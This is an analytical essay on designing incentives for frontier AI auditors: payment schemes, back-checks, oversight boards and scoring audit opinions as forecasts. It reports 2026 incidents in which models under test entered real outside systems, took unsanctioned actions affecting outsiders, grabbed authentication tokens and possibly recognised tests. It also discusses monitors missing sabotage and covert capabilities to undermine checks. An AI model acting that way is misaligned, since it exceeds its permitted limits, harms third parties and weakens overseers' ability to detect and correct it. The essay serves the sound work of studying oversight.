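Companies in the model know how careful their auditor is before they decide how safe to be. If they can't tell, bounties can keep careful auditing from collapsing completely, but only while some companies remain unsafe. A careful auditor covers the extra cost of that care when the bounty, multiplied by the 60% detection rate and the share of unsafe companies, is at least 1. With a bounty of 5, at least a third of companies must be unsafe. With a bounty of 20, one in twelve is enough.

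The vigilant payment depends on a stronger assumption, that the government always discovers when an auditor has missed an unsafe company. Suppose it discovers only a share m of these misses. When companies are safe only under careful auditors, a careless auditor expects to keep g(1 − m) of a payment g, while a careful one earns g − 1. Careful work therefore pays better only if

g × m > 1.

If the government waits for disasters, and an unsafe company has a 1% chance of causing one, the payment must be more than 100 times the extra cost of careful work. Back-checks greatly reduce the payment needed. If a second team rechecks 20% of audits and detects 75% of what the first team missed in them, it catches 15% of all misses (m), and the payment must be about 6.7 times the extra cost. If careful work costs an extra $100,000, about $670,000 must be at risk in every audit.

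The main example also gives an unsafe company a 60% chance of disaster, so it doesn't model rare failures. When the risk is low, letting companies skip safety work can even be better for society in the model, because society loses more from slowing them down than from the disasters. Bova and colleagues show that careful auditing is worthwhile in more cases if disasters also harm the public, as an AI catastrophe would.

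Vigilant payments also worked less well when the simulation had 10 AI companies instead of 50, and only six companies have signed the accord. The model leaves out bribery, though Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company racing for a large prize could offer an auditor more than the government does. Random assignment would make such deals harder to arrange in advance, and back-checks would make them riskier.

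### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

Under the accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied audit systems in nine industries and describes auditors chosen by their clients as lenient, because they want to be chosen again. It didn't measure how well each system worked, so Gujarat is stronger evidence. The risk of leniency may be greater in AI because many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on an AI company's money, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out.

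Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors may soften their criticism to keep their access to future models. Some groups are less exposed to this pressure. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers would set the group back but not threaten its survival.

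Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, that auditors wait before moving to or from an AI company, and that audit firms avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit income from one client to 10% or 15% of the total. An auditor who worked only for the accord's six companies, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from each client. Brundage and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

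Brundage and colleagues also want auditors' pay to be independent of their findings, but say this isn't enough while the audited companies choose who gets the next contract. Regulators could pay auditors from a central pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or the money could come from insurers, business customers or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options, but they call for progress towards them by the end of 2026. They see insurers as natural employers of auditors because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. That argument is weaker for catastrophes, since an insurer has little reason to care about losses beyond what its policies cover.

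Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents AI developers and so has the opposite interest, describes developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers know their systems best, but a company that sets the timing and depth of an audit can also keep the auditor away from a problem.

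Commercial audit firms also have reasons to want rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects auditors who work properly from rivals who undercut them. Its author, an auditor, would benefit from such protection, but Gujarat's prices show that undercutting can happen. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, questions whether a firm can be objective about safety controls it helped design. A central pool wouldn't solve that problem unless it also excluded firms with consulting contracts.

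Changing who pays also doesn't ensure that auditors examine the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Random assignment also can't remove a bias that the whole pool shares. Curi reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. If most auditors in a pool had such ties, choosing one at random wouldn't address that criticism.

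### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay higher salaries than a government agency. Until it exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality, including how often auditors given the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

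A company or government that controlled this body could influence every audit at once. To reduce that risk, Brundage and colleagues propose several funding sources, board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for more than one government in appointing and removing the board. Recent events support the last proposal. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office.

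Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to be more involved in industries with greater risks and more sensitive information, such as nuclear power. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings, and leave most other audits to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that this could take hundreds of staff in the United States or the EU. The policy organisation interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit and oversee independent evaluators.

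### Back-checks by a second team

Brundage and colleagues mention checking an AI audit by having a separate auditor repeat it with the same access. If the second auditor sees less than the first, nobody can tell whether they disagree because they judged differently or because they saw different evidence. But equal access also exposes the company's secrets to more outsiders.

Back-checking one audit in five adds 20% to the total bill if a back-check costs as much as the original audit. That rate worked in Gujarat, where a team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants has a 3.5% chance of avoiding one, compared with 64% for an AI auditor with two clients.

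A board could instead have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit, so that no auditor could expect to avoid being checked. This would cost more than 20% of what the original audits cost, because the second team would have to learn every company's systems. Repeating tests can reveal invented or careless results but not a flaw that the tests could never detect, so the board should also pay for an occasional full audit in which the second team chooses its own methods.

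A second audit could also delay a release. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and a second audit of that length could add another six. The second team could instead work after the release on a saved copy of the system. That would still hold the first auditor to account, but any flaw the second team found would already have reached the public.

The choice of second team also matters, because a rival that wants the auditor's contract has a reason to exaggerate mistakes, and a friend may overlook them and expect the same in return. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat were not competing for the auditors' contracts, but Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years. For AI, a government institute could recheck the audits, and the board could test the institute with planted flaws too.

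Finally, the second team can be wrong. Gujarat's back-checkers measured pollution with standard methods, whereas a second AI auditor may raise a false alarm. Suppose 2% of systems are flawed, each team catches 75% of flawed systems and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and the teams' errors are independent. If the first team finds nothing and the second reports a flaw, the chance that the flaw is real is only about 7%. A board that cut the first team's pay after every such disagreement would usually be punishing auditors who were right. It should cut pay only after the second team has demonstrated the flaw, for example by reproducing the dangerous behaviour while the first team watches.

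## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: which parts of an audit opinion can be scored

A second team can confirm a flaw by reproducing it, but it can't confirm an auditor's overall opinion of a company's risk that way. METR published such an opinion on 20 October 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. A board could score some of METR's statements within months, but the most important one, that the risk was low, is the hardest to score.

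### Anthropic's claim and METR's verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model working inside a powerful organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make serious harm more likely later. Anthropic rated this risk "low". Its February rating was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

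Many of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument depend on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on them without leaving evidence. That claim lets Anthropic treat the absence of observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. The evidence would be much weaker if models did have these capabilities. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument, along with the chance that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

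METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

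METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to them as none. By that standard, a review of one document is a limited audit, even if its reasoning is good.

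A verdict that depends on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date as models improve. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026), METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that these tasks were too few or too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR's October verdict should have an expiry date, such as the day Anthropic starts using a more capable model, because the risk could then rise even if every safeguard stayed the same.

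### What could check each statement

The table sorts METR's main statements, and one of Anthropic's, by the evidence that could show them to be right or wrong.

| Statement | What could check it |
|---|---|
| METR: the risk of catastrophe was low in July 2026 | Later events, but only if "low" has a number, and then very slowly |
| METR: the main reason is that capabilities were limited | A second team that tests whether the models can carry out the harmful steps in isolation |
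| METR: the report is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | Documents, if other reviewers can read the internal version |
| METR: monitoring is weaker than public evidence suggests | Documents, or planted sabotage attempts |
| METR: the methods might not detect a higher risk | Planted flaws |
| Anthropic: its analysis of how harm could happen is sufficient | Nothing yet available |

An unforeseen kind of disaster would refute the last statement, but no test can confirm it, because testers can only try the kinds of harm they have thought of.

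Documents can show whether an auditor described the evidence correctly and whether it ignored anything important, but not always whether it drew the right conclusion. Two careful reviewers could read the same files and disagree. In its separate assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

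Even so, publishing the evidence helps to expose bad auditors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators give only a high-level judgement, hardly anyone can tell whether they investigated properly. She adds that requiring evaluators to explain their evidence and methods will make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. This standard would also apply to her own work, since she took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

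### Three statements rewritten as forecasts

To score an opinion, a board needs a probability, a date and a resolution rule (what would count as "yes" and who decides). METR already sets dates for some of its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed four AI companies over a stated four-week period. But METR gave no probabilities in its October review, so the figures in these examples are invented.

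- **The risk is low.** There is a 0.1% chance that Mythos 5 or Model 2 will cause more than $1 billion of damage by 15 July 2027 by acting against its operators' instructions. A panel that neither Anthropic nor METR appoints will decide.
- **The monitoring is weak.** There is a 70% chance that Anthropic's monitoring will miss at least 20 of 200 sabotage attempts that an outside red team makes in a copy of its internal systems by 31 March 2027. An attempt counts as missed if no alert reaches a person within 24 hours.
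- **The methods might not detect a higher risk.** There is a 60% chance that Anthropic's usual alignment tests will clear at least two of five models that an outside team has trained to sabotage research. The team will reveal which models they are on 30 June 2027.

The forecast about damage leaves out most of what METR meant, because Anthropic's definition includes actions that only make later harm more likely. If a model corrupted a safety study in 2026 and this contributed to a disaster in 2030, the forecast would already have resolved as "no". As with auditors A and B, a year without a failure would barely help distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

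The forecast about monitoring loses less and resolves within months. If the monitor misses 20 or more attempts, the auditor who said 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09, and a rival who said 30% gets 0.49. But the red team can make only the attempts it thinks of, while a real saboteur could choose a moment when nobody is watching. The forecast also treats a monitor that misses 20 attempts the same as one that misses 150. The board can fix this by asking for the probabilities of several numbers of misses.

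The forecast about Anthropic's methods uses planted misalignment, which may be easier or harder to find than natural misalignment, as the auditing games showed. It also covers only one way of being wrong, since Anthropic's tests could catch all five planted saboteurs and still miss a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

Cotra would probably object that scoring audit opinions is premature. She writes that companies' claims about safety are too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove", and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence, as scientists do. A board can score auditors while producing that evidence by asking them to forecast the result of each investigation before it begins. The forecasts show which auditors already understood the system.

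### The 2026 incidents as ground truth

Several disclosures between July and September 2026 revealed that models under test had entered real outside systems. The largest case was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more. In these, Claude models were taking hacking tests and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs.

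None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't refute a rating of "low" or "very low". They do provide ground truth for a narrower question, whether models would exceed the limits of a test and affect outsiders. They also show that a board would have to word that question carefully.

Forecasts can be hard to score because people can agree on what a model did but not on what it means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. In its September assessment, Anthropic revised this view and judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. A forecast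 that "a Claude model will behave in a misaligned way" could therefore have resolved as "no" under the letter and "yes" under the assessment, while a forecast that "a Claude model will enter an outside system without permission" would have resolved as "yes" under both. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, similarly urged that policymakers have reliable facts about what evaluators have observed.

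Late discoveries also make scoring difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. This incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose one auditor had given a 60% chance, and another a 10% chance, that a Claude model would enter an outside system during a test between January and March. On 1 April their Brier scores would have been 0.36 and 0.01. After the discovery they would have been 0.16 and 0.81. A board should treat early scores as provisional and withhold some of each auditor's pay until late discoveries have had time to emerge.

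The discovery also shows a benefit of auditing that no score would capture, since Anthropic found the gap while preparing for METR's review.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Those four served as a test of the search, as planted flaws would. Finding all four is compatible with a detection rate anywhere between 40% and 100%, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like. The result is reassuring, but the search could have missed other serious incidents.

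The base rate depends heavily on which cases the board counts. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while 9 in 43 is about 1 in 5, nearly 10,000 times higher. Both figures could be correct, because the setups differed and Anthropic and AISI counted different kinds of behaviour. An auditor who forecast "the chance of an incident per test" without naming the kind of test could claim success with almost any number.

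### Credit and blame for earlier assessments

Several published assessments had described related behaviour before the disclosures. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Its threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations and the deliberate pursuit of dangerous goals. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's warnings that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, sent unauthorised emails and aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital keys to other systems).

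In March, METR (2026) agreed with that rating but pointed out that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misaligned behaviour. It suspected that they might have missed more, partly because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. In its June progress report, METR (2026) gave breaking out of sandboxes (isolated environments that companies use for testing) as an example of AI agents knowingly going beyond what users intended.

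Anthropic and METR deserve credit for identifying the kind of behaviour that later caused trouble. METR deserves some additional credit for its suspicion about Opus 4.6, since an early version of that model had already entered an outside system in January, although nobody knew it. But the credit should be modest, because an auditor can write that "there may be other problems" about almost any model. If auditors give this warning for 95% of flawed models and 90% of sound ones, it raises the odds of a flaw by only about 6%.

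METR also wrote in March that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. The January incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict that statement about public use, but it shows how long an incident can go unnoticed. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing a major incident in its first few weeks, and a safe one has a 5% chance. If people notice every incident, having no reports cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by 47%. If they notice only one incident in five, it cuts them by 9%. It would be unfair to blame METR for not knowing about the January incident, but a scorer could reasonably ask how likely METR thought it was that anyone would notice one.

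Other assessments deserve neither credit nor blame. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR assessed what the model could do but didn't predict whether it would respect the limits of a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran simulations in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts. These results showed what models might do in scenarios designed to tempt them, but didn't include estimates of how often they would do it elsewhere. METR's October review came after the incidents, so METR can't be credited with foreseeing them there. The seven-month delay in finding the January incident is consistent with METR's doubts about detection, but one late discovery can't show how common such delays are.

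To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, a board should also collect the warnings that haven't come true.

### Warnings that prevent their own test

After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra, and AISI stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests. If such a change prevents another incident, an auditor whose warning prompted it will score worse than one who saw no danger.

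For some warnings, the company can save a copy of the system from before the repair. If an auditor warned that the monitor would miss sabotage, a second team can test the old monitor in isolation while the company uses the new one. The company can also run the old monitor alongside the new one and record what the old one would have missed. Running both adds almost no risk, but attempts that get past both monitors will go undetected.

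But a saved copy can't show how users, attackers and other companies would have responded to a release. The board might therefore ask for the chance of failure if the company releases the system unchanged, and score the answer only if the release goes ahead. This gives the auditor new reasons to lie. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* points out that an ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't ensure honesty when people see the result of only one decision.

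In that 2012 paper's model, an expert gives the probability of each outcome under each possible action, and a decision maker then chooses one action by a rule announced in advance.

Suppose the board delays every system with a forecast failure probability above 5%. An auditor who believes the risk is 2% can expect a Brier penalty of 0.0196 for saying so, but no penalty for saying 6%, because the board then delays the release. Giving the auditor a reward of 1 minus the Brier score for each release instead encourages understating the risk. An auditor who believes the risk is 20% earns nothing by saying so, because the board delays the release, but can expect to earn 0.81 by saying 4%.

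### Giving every option a chance

In a decision market, someone chooses between options using forecasts of what each would lead to. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward dishonesty under any scoring rule. The computer scientists Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and their co-authors worked out a remedy, in which the decision maker chooses at random. Better options can have much higher chances, but every option must have some chance.

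The board then divides each score by the chance that the option had of being chosen. If a release has probability φ of going ahead and the auditor's score after a release would be S, the expected score is

φ × (S/φ) + (1 − φ) × 0 = S.

φ cancels, so an auditor can't gain by making the release more or less likely. It does best by reporting its honest probability, as under an ordinary proper scoring rule.

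Suppose the board releases a system 95% of the time if the forecast risk is 5% or less, and 5% of the time if the forecast is higher. The auditor who believes the risk is 2% now expects a penalty of 0.0196 for saying 2% and 0.0212 for saying 6%, so exaggerating no longer lowers the expected penalty. The auditor who believes the risk is 20% expects a reward of 0.84 for saying 20% and 0.81 for saying 4%.

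If the board releases a system only 5% of the time after the auditor warns against it, the auditor's score for each such release is multiplied by 20. For a forecast of a 20% chance of failure, the penalty is 0.8 if the system works safely and 12.8 if it fails. When the board blocks the release, the penalty is zero. These scores are right on average but vary widely. After 20 such warnings, there is a 36% chance that the board has released none of the systems and so learned nothing about the auditor.

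### Why a board can't gamble on dangerous releases

This remedy would require a board to release systems that it believes are dangerous. If a system has a 20% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, releasing it with 5% probability to score one forecast has an expected cost to society of $100 million. No regulator could justify that to the people harmed, who never agreed to take part in a test of auditors.

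Lowering the chance of release doesn't solve the problem. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small chances make rewards highly variable and expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm falls to $2,000, but each score is multiplied by a million. Under a contract with $1 million at stake per point, a failure after a forecast of 20% would cost the auditor $640 billion. The board would also be able to score only about one in a million warnings.

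Auditors must also believe that the board would carry out a release chosen by chance. If they expect the board to cancel any such release, they have the same incentive to lie as under the earlier rule. A promise to release a system with a 20% chance of disaster is hard to believe, and a board that kept it would be reckless.

Randomising could work for small decisions that a company can reverse. Suppose an auditor warns that a new office assistant will send emails without permission. The company could give it to a random half of the employees who agree to a trial, and delay every email briefly so that someone can stop it. A release probability of 50% only doubles the scores, and the board would soon see whether the auditor was right. A company could also choose at random between two monitors that both meet its safety standard, or between repairing a minor fault this week and next week.

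Someone other than the auditor should choose which decisions are safe enough to randomise, based on the worst harm that could plausibly result. If the choice depended on the auditor's own forecast, an auditor could avoid being scored by exaggerating the danger. Success on these small decisions would still be weak evidence of how well an auditor judges catastrophes, for the same reason that accuracy on minor incidents is.

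For dangerous systems, the board needs forecasts it can score without a release. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes using proxy forecasts in place of random decisions. In an AI audit, the proxy could be the result of a second team's test on a saved copy of the system. An auditor who warned that a model would sabotage research if released would also forecast how often it would do so in 500 isolated trials. The board could then score that forecast even if the company delayed the release.
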